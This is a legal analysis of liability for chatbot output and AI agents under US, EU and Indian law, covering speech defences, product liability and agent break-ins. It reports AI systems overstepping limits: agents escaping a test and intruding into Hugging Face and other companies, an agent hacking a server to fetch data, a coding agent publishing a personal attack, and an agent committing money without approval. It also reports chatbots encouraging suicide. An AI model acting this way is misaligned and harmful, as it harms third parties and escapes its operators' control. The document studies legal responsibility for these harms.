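Even if a court treats a chatbot's reply as speech, the First Amendment may not protect it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating a crime only if the words are directed at producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. The test leaves room for angry political speech because listeners normally have time to think and hear opposing views. It rarely fits a chatbot's reply, as in the planned attack case, where the man spends days preparing and the chatbot advocates nothing.

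Salib also points out that a chatbot's threat could be better protected than a person's. Incitement under *Brandenburg* requires intent, and *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) requires at least recklessness before a state can punish a threat. If software has no intentions and its developer never saw the reply, nobody has the required state of mind. Courts could examine the company's state of mind instead, as they do for actual malice. That might work for recklessness, since a company can ignore warnings, but it would rarely establish incitement because few developers intend to cause a riot.

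Speech integral to a crime, such as hiring a killer or demanding a ransom, is also unprotected, because the law punishes the crime rather than an opinion. Two prosecutions over suicide are closer to the encouraged suicide case than Osbourne's song is. William Melchert-Dinkel posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. Ruling on his case in 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide, but held that the state could punish assisting it, even with words. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction. She had told her boyfriend to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide.

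A chatbot that explains a method to a suicidal teenager, or urges the teenager on at the last moment, resembles those cases. One that spends several months presenting suicide as reasonable is closer to the encouragement that Minnesota could not ban. Both defendants also meant what they wrote or said, so the family would have to persuade a court that a developer's carelessness is enough for liability.

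On the planned attack, The College Fix's *Accusations grow over ChatGPT's possible role in Florida State U. shooting* quotes the law professor John Banzhaf, who points to a suit over a book that someone used as a guide to murder, in which the publishers' First Amendment defence failed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue over *Hit Man*, an instruction manual. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, a concession that AI developers are unlikely to make.

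### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student, has pleaded not guilty to murder. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* is a suit on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the suit alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. OpenAI replied that the answers were factual and publicly available. Law360 reports that the company has also argued in court that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of such information.

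In October 2026 the widow of a shooting victim told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on this argument by early December.

Accurate public facts are the hardest chatbot output to punish. They do not deceive anyone or advocate anything, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected people who publish truthful, lawfully obtained information. A rule that made ChatGPT liable for telling a user when a university building is busy would be difficult to confine to chatbots, because search engines and the university's own website may supply the same information.

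The widow's emphasis on conduct is therefore sensible. A duty to refer a dangerous series of questions to a human reviewer would leave the answers available. It would still burden speech somewhat, since people who know a company may report them will ask fewer questions.

The allegations include more than neutral facts. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the gunman's questions did not obviously reveal a murderous purpose, but it also quotes a journalist's summary that ChatGPT told him a shooting would get more media attention if it involved several children. A criminologist might ask about media attention too, so a court would need to see the whole conversation. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said a person who gave the same help would face a murder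 charge. His comparison assumes that the person understood the plan, which the claimants would have to prove about OpenAI.

### Combining the speech defence with Section 230

A developer that calls a chatbot's reply its own speech gives claimants a strong argument against Section 230 immunity. TikTok lost its immunity defence in *Anderson* on the same reasoning.

The two defences can be consistent. The bookseller in *Smith v. California* had First Amendment rights in selling books that other people wrote. A social network can similarly argue that its arrangement of posts is expression while the posts remain their authors' information, though *Anderson* rejected that combination. That distinction does little for a developer when the lawsuit is about the generated sentence itself, because the sentence has no separate author.

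A developer that relies only on users' right to receive chatbot output avoids claiming authorship, but this argument doesn't help under Section 230, which covers only content provided by someone else. If the output is nobody's speech, it is hard to say who else provided it. Only the claim that the output is the user's speech supports both the First Amendment and Section 230 defences, and that claim fits an edited photograph much better than a chatbot's answer to a teenager.

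American procedure lets a defendant plead inconsistent defences, so a developer may try them all. The greater risk is that plaintiffs could use the developer's evidence against it. To prove that a chatbot's reply is its own speech, a developer would have to show that its staff deliberately shaped what the model says, and a family suing it could use the same documents to show that the staff could have shaped it differently. Character Technologies could avoid much of this risk by emphasising its users' speech rights instead of its own.

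## Product manufacturer in the European Union and India

The European Union has largely settled by legislation whether a chatbot is a product, a question American judges are still deciding case by case. Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software among products, and the recitals name AI systems as an example. India's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 2019, defines products as physical goods, so claimants there may do better to sue over a deficient service.

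### Software as a product

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers software whether the user installs it, opens it in a browser or subscribes to it, so OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would not exclude it from European product law. The 1985 directive it replaces covered "all movables" and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software supplied without a disc or a device. The new directive also covers free chatbots if a business supplies them in the course of a commercial activity.

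Any natural person who suffers damage can claim, including a bystander who never used the product, but companies cannot. The claimant must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but does not have to show carelessness.

### Developer, deployer and modifier

When a firm builds a companion app on a developer's model, the firm is the manufacturer of the app and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a flaw in the model makes the app defective, the victim can recover the whole loss from either company, and neither can exclude that liability in its terms of service. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the app's design, for example to standing instructions that tell the model to flirt with every user. A business that puts its own brand on another company's system also counts as a manufacturer. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the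 French AI publication ActuIA, applies that rule to companies that sell AI agents under their own names.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can become a manufacturer, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the danger or changes its nature. Retraining a general model on romantic dialogue and offering it to teenagers would probably count as a substantial change.

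However, the original developer keeps control over any modification that it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service will therefore struggle to argue that a customer's version is someone else's product. Downloadable weights are a harder case because, under a recital on connected components, the mere technical possibility of a connection is not consent, but a licence that expressly permits changes looks much more like consent.

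Many of the largest developers are American. If a manufacturer is based outside the European Union, its importer and any authorised representative it has appointed in the Union are liable alongside it.

### What makes a model defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular victim expected. The test resembles California's consumer-expectations test, and the claimant does not have to prove that a better design existed. Releasing a safer model does not by itself make a developer's older model defective.

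Several of the factors that courts must consider apply readily to chatbots. They include reasonably foreseeable use, including the foreseeable behaviour of children, and the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This weakens the usual defence that nobody at the company could have predicted a particular reply. The recitals also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would help a developer less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

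Courts ordinarily judge a product by the standards of the day it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control of it afterwards, courts use the standards of the day that control ended. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A chatbot that runs on the developer's servers never leaves the developer's control, so the developer has to keep up with rising expectations of safety and is liable for a flaw introduced by an update. This rule is less suited to weights that someone downloaded two years ago, because the developer can publish a new version but cannot make anyone install it.

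### Disclosure and presumptions

Articles 9 and 10 address the problem that the company holds most of the evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In a chatbot case, that could mean conversation logs, safety tests and reports of similar incidents. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to compile the material in an understandable form. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that companies may have to hand over communications with their in-house lawyers, which are not privileged in many member states.

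The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), assumes about 1,000 disclosure requests a year and 40 minutes of company work for each. Forty minutes is far too little for a dispute over months of conversation with a language model.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
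- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume causation.

A further presumption, in Article 10(4), matters most for AI. It applies when the claimant, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, or the link, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and add that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. Dario Amodei has admitted that developers do not know precisely why a model makes its choices. That lack of knowledge hinders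 American claimants, but European claimants can use his admission as evidence of excessive difficulty.

The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. Judges will also have to decide how far the "likely" standard falls below the ordinary standard of proof, which in many member states is a high degree of probability. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold than the Directive for how difficult it must be for a claimant to prove a case, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

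### The damage covered

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, which the recitals describe as a certified condition that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. A user could therefore claim for a diagnosed psychosis but not for being upset or humiliated.

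These rules exclude property that the victim uses only for work, but they cover a laptop used for both work and leisure. The rule for data is stricter and excludes data with any professional use. If a defective program deletes a family's only copies of its photographs, the family can recover the cost of restoring them, but a photographer who loses a client's pictures cannot recover that cost under these rules.

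Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The accountant in the invented crime case lost only clients, so the accountant has no product liability claim and must rely on the reputational claims that German courts have been hearing. The woman in the sexual deepfake might have a claim if the picture caused medically certified depression, but not for the invasion of privacy alone.

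### Is a chatbot's answer information?

Developers' best argument against product liability is the final wording of recital 13, which treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the contents of media files and e-books. The original 2022 proposal excluded only source code, as "pure information", according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

The exclusion follows a ruling of the Court of Justice, *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and was unrelated to the newspaper's physical characteristics. A developer would argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is no different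 from the newspaper's.

The comparison has a weakness. The newspaper only carried the advice, and its paper and ink would have worked equally well with correct advice on them. A chatbot's function is to generate answers, so a tendency to generate dangerous ones is a characteristic of the software. The recital's examples are also files with fixed content, whereas a chatbot generates an answer only when it runs. The same recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

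Another recital helps claimants by treating the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of the product. Traffic data are information, yet the manufacturer can be liable if they are dangerously wrong. The drafters evidently did not intend something to lose its status as a product because it causes harm through the information it provides.

The binding articles do not exclude information, and a recital can guide their interpretation but not override them. The best reading is probably that a claimant cannot base a claim on one false or harmful sentence, but can base it on the system being prone to produce such sentences in dangerous situations. This distinction is close to the one Judge Conway drew in *Garcia* and will be just as hard to apply. The Court of Justice cannot rule on this until a case arises under the new rules.

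### Defences and the open-source exemption

A manufacturer can ordinarily avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. That defence is not available when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. It is therefore of little use to the developer of a hosted chatbot.

Article 11 also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge during the time it controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, the defect is its tendency to do so, and researchers and journalists have described such chatbots for years. A developer is therefore unlikely to succeed by arguing that it could not have foreseen a particular reply.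 The defence is more promising for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before, but for a hosted model it would no longer apply once the failure became known. Member states may limit the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep its longstanding exclusion, while Germany retains the defence except for genetically engineered products.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A researcher who posts a small model on a public repository is exempt, and if a company builds that model into an app, only the company is liable. The exemption ends if the software is supplied for money or in return for personal data used for more than security, compatibility or interoperability.

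It is doubtful whether the big open-weight models qualify for the exemption. Some have licences that restrict their use, whereas the recitals describe software that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute. A company may also release weights to win customers for its paid services. Januschewsky (2026), writing for small software businesses in Austria in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that even a free tool on a company's website would be exempt, because the business context matters more than whether the tool is free.

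### Start date and national laws

The new Directive covers products that first reach the Union market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. It originally gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, corrected the date in May.

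A chatbot that has been available since 2022 can still come under the new rules, because a substantial modification, even one made by an update or by continuous learning, counts as a new release on the day it happens. Replacing the underlying model with a much more capable one should usually qualify. But under the general definition, a change counts only if the developer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment, so a developer that planned for regular upgrades could argue that it is still supplying the old product. If that argument succeeded, courts would have to decide whether the 1985 rules cover software.

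At least four member states have passed their laws:

| Member state | Status |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Parliament adopted the law on 16 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law on 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Amended its Civil Obligations Act on 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | The Bundestag passed the law on 8 October 2026, with publication on 27 October |
| Sweden | A parliamentary committee endorsed the bill on 19 November 2026, with a vote planned for 25 November |
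| Austria | Had a draft but no government bill before parliament on 4 December 2026 |

The first three dates come from Reed Smith, and the German and Austrian ones from Januschewsky. The number may be higher, because Reed Smith found in late summer that Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their bills in the autumn. It found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), the Swedish Act would start on 1 January 2027, which is more than three weeks late.

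Delay in transposing the Directive matters because a directive, unlike the Digital Services Act, does not by itself create obligations between private parties. A Spanish family could not sue a developer under the Directive. Spanish courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, and if that failed, the family could seek compensation from the Spanish state.

### The AI Liability Directive

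In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault had caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, and the directive would not have created a new ground of liability. Because it followed national law on which losses count, it could have helped with reputational and purely financial harm, which product law leaves out.

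The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims outside product law therefore depend on national rules. French law allows a claim for almost any loss caused by someone's fault, while the main German provision protects listed interests, such as health and property, and generally excludes pure economic loss. According to the explanatory notes to the German bill, victims can still bring these fault-based claims alongside the new ones.

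The withdrawal is still controversial. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps it left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision in October 2026 after lawmakers called for the proposal's revival. The centrist groups disagree about AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have made a new proposal.

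### The two test cases in Europe

The family in the encouraged suicide case would have a stronger product claim in Europe than in most American states. The chatbot is a product, the law covers death, and the court must consider how children foreseeably behave. The family could obtain the developer's tests and logs, and could argue that a chatbot that presents suicide to a child as reasonable is malfunctioning as obviously as an exploding bottle. A judge may hesitate to accept that argument because the fault emerged gradually over months. The family could then rely on Article 10(4) and show that the design was likely to be defective and a likely cause of the death.

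The developer would answer that the family is complaining about words, which are information, so the family would do better to base its claim on the system's design, as American claimants do. The developer might also blame the teenager, because the court may reduce compensation when the victim was at fault. That argument would be weak against a distressed child but stronger against an adult. If the parents failed to supervise the teenager, that would not reduce the child's own claim, because the parents are third parties to it. National law decides what relatives can claim for themselves. In Germany, they can claim funeral costs, lost financial support and an award for grief.

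People injured in the planned attack can claim as bystanders. Under Article 13, a developer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. The attacker's crime is therefore not a defence in itself, though it would be an obstacle for an American claimant.

The victims would probably lose anyway. The chatbot gave accurate facts from public sources, which are the clearest example of information in its output. The public is also probably not entitled to expect a chatbot to withhold facts that any search engine supplies. The victims could not rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions, because the recitals limit foreseeable use in that context to lawful behaviour. Causation would be as hard to prove as in the United States, because the man could have found the same facts elsewhere.

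### India's definition of a product

Chapter VI of India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 lets a consumer claim compensation for harm from a defective product against its manufacturer, its seller or a "product service provider", someone who provides a service related to a product. The manufacturer is liable for errors in making the product, defective design, departures from its specifications, broken express warranties, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A seller is liable in narrower circumstances, such as when it substantially controlled the design or when the manufacturer is beyond the reach of Indian law. The latter condition could matter to an Indian company that resells a foreign chatbot.

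A chatbot may not meet the Act's definition of a product, which covers any article, goods, substance or raw material "which may be in gaseous, liquid, or solid state" and is "capable of delivery". A chatbot is in none of those states. A developer can add that the Act's definition of e-commerce includes "digital products", so Parliament could have mentioned them here too but did not. A claimant would reply that the definition of a product also covers "goods", which the Act defines as every kind of movable property, and that Indian courts have treated some software as goods.

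In *Tata Consultancy Services v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the state could charge sales tax on packaged software. The court reasoned that property counts as goods if it is useful and people can buy, sell, deliver, store and possess it, and that a program on a disc meets that test. It did not decide whether custom-made software is also goods. In a 2022 ruling on the antivirus company Quick Heal, the court treated the sale of software on a disc as a sale of goods even though the company kept supplying updates. But in *BSNL v. Union of India* (2006), it held that the electromagnetic waves that carry telephone calls are not goods, because a subscriber cannot possess them or take delivery.

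A hosted chatbot is closer to the telephone network, because the user receives answers but never a copy of the model. Downloaded weights fit the *Tata* test much better. All three rulings concerned tax, however, and a consumer commission could read a statute meant to protect consumers more generously.

### Suing over a deficient service

A claimant can avoid the definition by treating the chatbot as a service. The Act defines a deficiency in a service as any fault or inadequacy in the quality or manner of performance that the law or a contract requires, including negligence that causes loss or injury. The claimant must therefore prove more than under strict liability, but need not show that the chatbot is a physical thing.

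Another obstacle is that the Act excludes services rendered free of charge. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of its ChatGPT Go plan, so many potential claimants have never paid. In *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha* (1995), the Supreme Court held that patients treated free can still be consumers if the hospital charges others, because the paying patients finance the free care. By analogy, a chatbot's paying users finance its free users. A claimant could also argue that users pay with their data, but that point is unsettled.

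India's consumer commissions are cheap to use. A complaint over a subscription would start at the district commission where the consumer lives, because the level of commission depends on the price paid rather than the compensation sought. An arbitration clause in the developer's terms does not block the complaint. The commissions decide mostly on written evidence and aim to finish within three to five months, so they are poorly suited to a dispute between experts about a model's training. When a defect in goods needs testing, the commission sends a sealed sample to a laboratory, but this makes little sense for software that answers differently each time. The Act also lacks the Directive's presumptions for technically complex cases.

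As of early December 2026, no Indian consumer commission appears to have decided a claim over harm caused by a chatbot's replies.

### The two test cases in India

In the encouraged suicide case, the parents can bring the complaint as the teenager's legal heirs. Chapter VI counts death as harm, along with mental agony that accompanies an injury, but not commercial or economic loss. The parents should plead both defective design and deficient service, because a commission that decides the chatbot is not a product could still find the developer negligent for ignoring months of warning signs. The Act also allows punitive damages. The developer would probably invoke section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects it only if the chatbot's replies count as a third party's information.

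The people injured in the planned attack would be worse off in India than in Europe. Chapter VI compensates harm to consumers, and the consumer was the attacker, so bystanders have no claim under it. They would have to sue in an ordinary civil court and prove negligence. The Supreme Court developed a rule of absolute liability for enterprises engaged in hazardous activities after a 1985 gas leak in Delhi, but a court is unlikely to extend it to a chatbot that repeated public facts.

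## When the model acts: liability for AI agents

In the planned attack case, the man had to use the chatbot's answers himself, but an AI agent can carry out the harmful step. In the last of the five test cases, a business tells an agent to fetch a dataset, and the agent breaks into a third party's protected server and copies the data. The server's owner objects to the break-in, not to anything the agent wrote, so the dispute is about who acted, who controlled the agent and who could have foreseen what it would do.

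### The break-in under the three labels

Classifying the developer as a publisher does not help the owner, because the agent made no statement about the owner to anybody. The related free-speech defence does not help the developer much either, even though the agent's commands consisted of text. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that illegal conduct is not protected merely because people carry it out partly through language.

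Some agents do cause harm through words. Yao describes an incident from February 2026 in which a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. A claim by the maintainer would be for defamation. Because one agent can take several kinds of action, the right classification depends on which action caused the harm.

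The safe harbours do not protect the developer either, because the server's owner is not suing over information that somebody else supplied. If the service keeps the copied data in the business's account, a safe harbour might cover the storage, but it would not cover the break-in.

Product law suits a complaint about the agent's design, but it rarely covers the kind of loss the server's owner suffered. The owner can argue that the agent should have stopped when the server refused it access. But American courts generally reject product claims for purely financial loss, and copying data does not damage it. Although the new European rules treat the agent as a product, they compensate only individuals, and they cover destroyed data, not copied data. A product claim would be stronger if the agent had wiped a clinic's records and a patient had received the wrong drug. When a break-in injures nobody,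 the owner has to rely on hacking statutes and general tort law.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses include the cost of investigating an intrusion, which may be most of the server owner's loss.

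In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns the AI company Perplexity's Comet browser, whose Assistant can browse and buy products in a user's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site, but Perplexity let users continue using it there and avoided Amazon's blocks by not identifying the Assistant as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the Assistant from Amazon, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit had held that users' permission was not enough to authorize access after Facebook had withdrawn its own.

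On 4 August a Ninth Circuit panel vacated that order. The judges reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They then had to decide who had used it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the answer depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not.

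The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA and a similar California statute, on the evidence available at an early stage. The result could differ if a company had more control over its agent or if its own servers contacted the website. The judges also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the case continues in the trial court.

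At the hearing in June, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The panel did not need to answer, but the intruding agent raises the same question. The business never sent the agent to that server, so it is hard to say the business intentionally accessed it. If the agent runs on the developer's machines, the developer may be the one that accessed the server, but it did not intend to either. So probably nobody has violated the Act. That result is defensible for a criminal statute, but it leaves the server's owner without the most convenient claim.

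Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that the location of the software is a poor test because agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. The provider would share the user's permission to enter a site unless it used the visit for its own purposes. This rule makes sense for shopping, where the user has an account, but it is little help with a break-in, where the user has no permission to share.

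### When the developer gives the order

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI set the goal and ran the test, and no customer was involved. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI did not find out until days later.

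Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had broken into three companies. Masnick (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit* that the models were told in some of the instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the developer was the person using the tool in both episodes, but intent is again the difficulty. Masnick reports a general consensus that the companies probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because no human decided to break in. The government did not have to prove that Robert Morris meant to cause damage when his self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. But it did have to prove that he intended to access the computers, and he had written the program to spread to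 other people's machines. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to confine its agents. Anthropic's position is weaker, because a company that runs such a test wants its model to attack something, though Anthropic believed the target was simulated.

Negligence fits these episodes much better. A configuration error is an ordinary mistake, and an expert can explain to a jury how a careful company would have checked the connection before starting the test.

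### Whose agent is it?

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for how the contractor does the job. The American restatement of agency law, which Wu quotes, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Strictly speaking, an AI agent has no principal, so courts can apply these rules only by analogy.

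The analogy gives conflicting answers. The agent was working for the business that wanted the dataset, so the business seems to be the principal. But the business had little control over how the agent worked. The developer trained the model and can change it, while the company that built the agent service on that model chose the agent's tools and passwords and which actions need approval. Courts have dealt with a similar split where one company lends another a crane and its driver, and they commonly ask which company had the right to control the act that caused the injury. Under that test, the developer or the company running the service is responsible for the break-in, because either could have blocked it.

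Treating the business as the agent's employer would be harsh. Employers are often liable even for forbidden acts that an employee commits to get the job done, as when a driver speeds to make a delivery on time. The agent broke in to get the dataset, so the business would be liable for an intrusion that it did not want and could not have prevented. The contractor analogy avoids that result, but the victim could not sue the agent as they could a human contractor.

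### AB 316 and reasonable care

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to a business that uses an agent as well as to the agent's developer.

AB 316 leaves other defences in place, so the developer may still argue that its conduct did not cause the break-in, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. The law also creates no liability, so the owner must still prove a claim. The argument that AB 316 bans had not had much success anyway. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the judges in Hamm treated Aesthetify's chatbot as a technical tool.

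In practice, judges may struggle to separate the banned argument, that the agent decided by itself, from the very similar permitted one, that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. A sensible court would want evidence for the second, such as tests in which the model respected access controls. The second argument has also been harder to make since the summer of 2026, because a developer can hardly call intrusion by an agent a surprise, even if it could not foresee which server the agent would enter. The November complaint lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, all by AI agents.

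The owner may find it harder to prove a recoverable loss than to prove foreseeability. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent unwanted emails through Intel's system had not committed trespass against its computers, because the emails neither damaged nor impaired them. If an agent quietly copies files, that may not be trespass either. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. An owner who had to shut down and rebuild the server has a stronger claim than one who only paid investigators.

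### Three versions of the break-in

Suppose a software company, the deployer, built the agent on a developer's model and sold it to the business, where an employee types the request.

In the first version, the employee tells the agent to break in. The employee has deliberately used a tool to do wrong, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling makes it easier to argue that the user accessed the server. The business is probably liable too, because its employee was doing its work. The developer can argue, as in the planned attack, that a deliberate crime is an independent cause, but that argument is weaker here because the agent did the hacking itself. If the employee plainly asked for a break-in and the model complied, the server's owner can argue that the purpose of the missing safeguard was to stop exactly this kind of crime. Most of the responsibility would still belong to the employee and the business.

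In the second version, the employee only asks for the dataset, but the deployer has given the agent too much access. The deployer stored an administrator's password for the third party's server, left over from an old contract, and turned off the prompt that asks a person to approve each login. The agent uses the password. This is ordinary carelessness, and the deployer should bear most of the loss. The developer's share depends on what it supplied. It has a good defence if approval prompts were on by default and its instructions warned against turning them off, but not if it sold the model as safe to run unsupervised.

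In the third version, the employee's request is innocent and the deployer's settings are sensible, but the agent discovers a flaw in the server and exploits it. Only the developer could have changed the model's behaviour. The owner's best argument is that the developer could have taken a modest precaution by making the agent stop and ask when a system refuses it access. Yao points out that the coding tools Claude Code and Codex already require approval for some risky actions, so this precaution is plainly feasible. A developer could fairly object to requiring approval before every network request, which would make the agent useless, but not to requiring it after a system has refused access.

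The division of fault matters less to the owner than to the defendants. In California, each defendant who shares the fault is liable for all of the victim's economic loss. If the clean-up costs $500,000 and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the deployer and 40% to the developer, the owner can collect the whole sum from the developer, which must then try to recover $300,000 from the deployer. A developer with small companies as customers therefore risks having to cover their share of the damages if they cannot pay.

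If the developer installed a reasonable check and the model evaded it in a way nobody had seen before, the owner cannot recover damages in negligence. Scholars have proposed ways to deal with harms that no human chose.

### Reading the agent's log

Yao proposes that a court examine the record of the interaction between the person and the system, identify the step that caused the harm, and classify it. If the person controlled each step, the system was a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the person set a goal and the system chose the means, the situation resembles hiring an independent contractor. If the system gave advice and a person acted on it, the rules on professional reliance apply. If the system drifted to a goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure so far from the job that the employer is no longer liable.

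In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao treats the sponsorship as a means the agent chose, because it still served the man's goal. The man would be responsible only if he had controlled or approved that step, and the companies behind the agent could be liable for letting it make such a commitment without asking him.

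The intruding agent falls into the same category. The log would contain the instruction to fetch the dataset and the steps leading from it to the server. The break-in was a means to the user's goal, so it was not drift, even in the version where the model chose it unprompted. The user is probably not liable, and the question is whether the developer or deployer should have required confirmation before a step that affected a third party. This result is sensible, and it depends on evidence a jury can understand.

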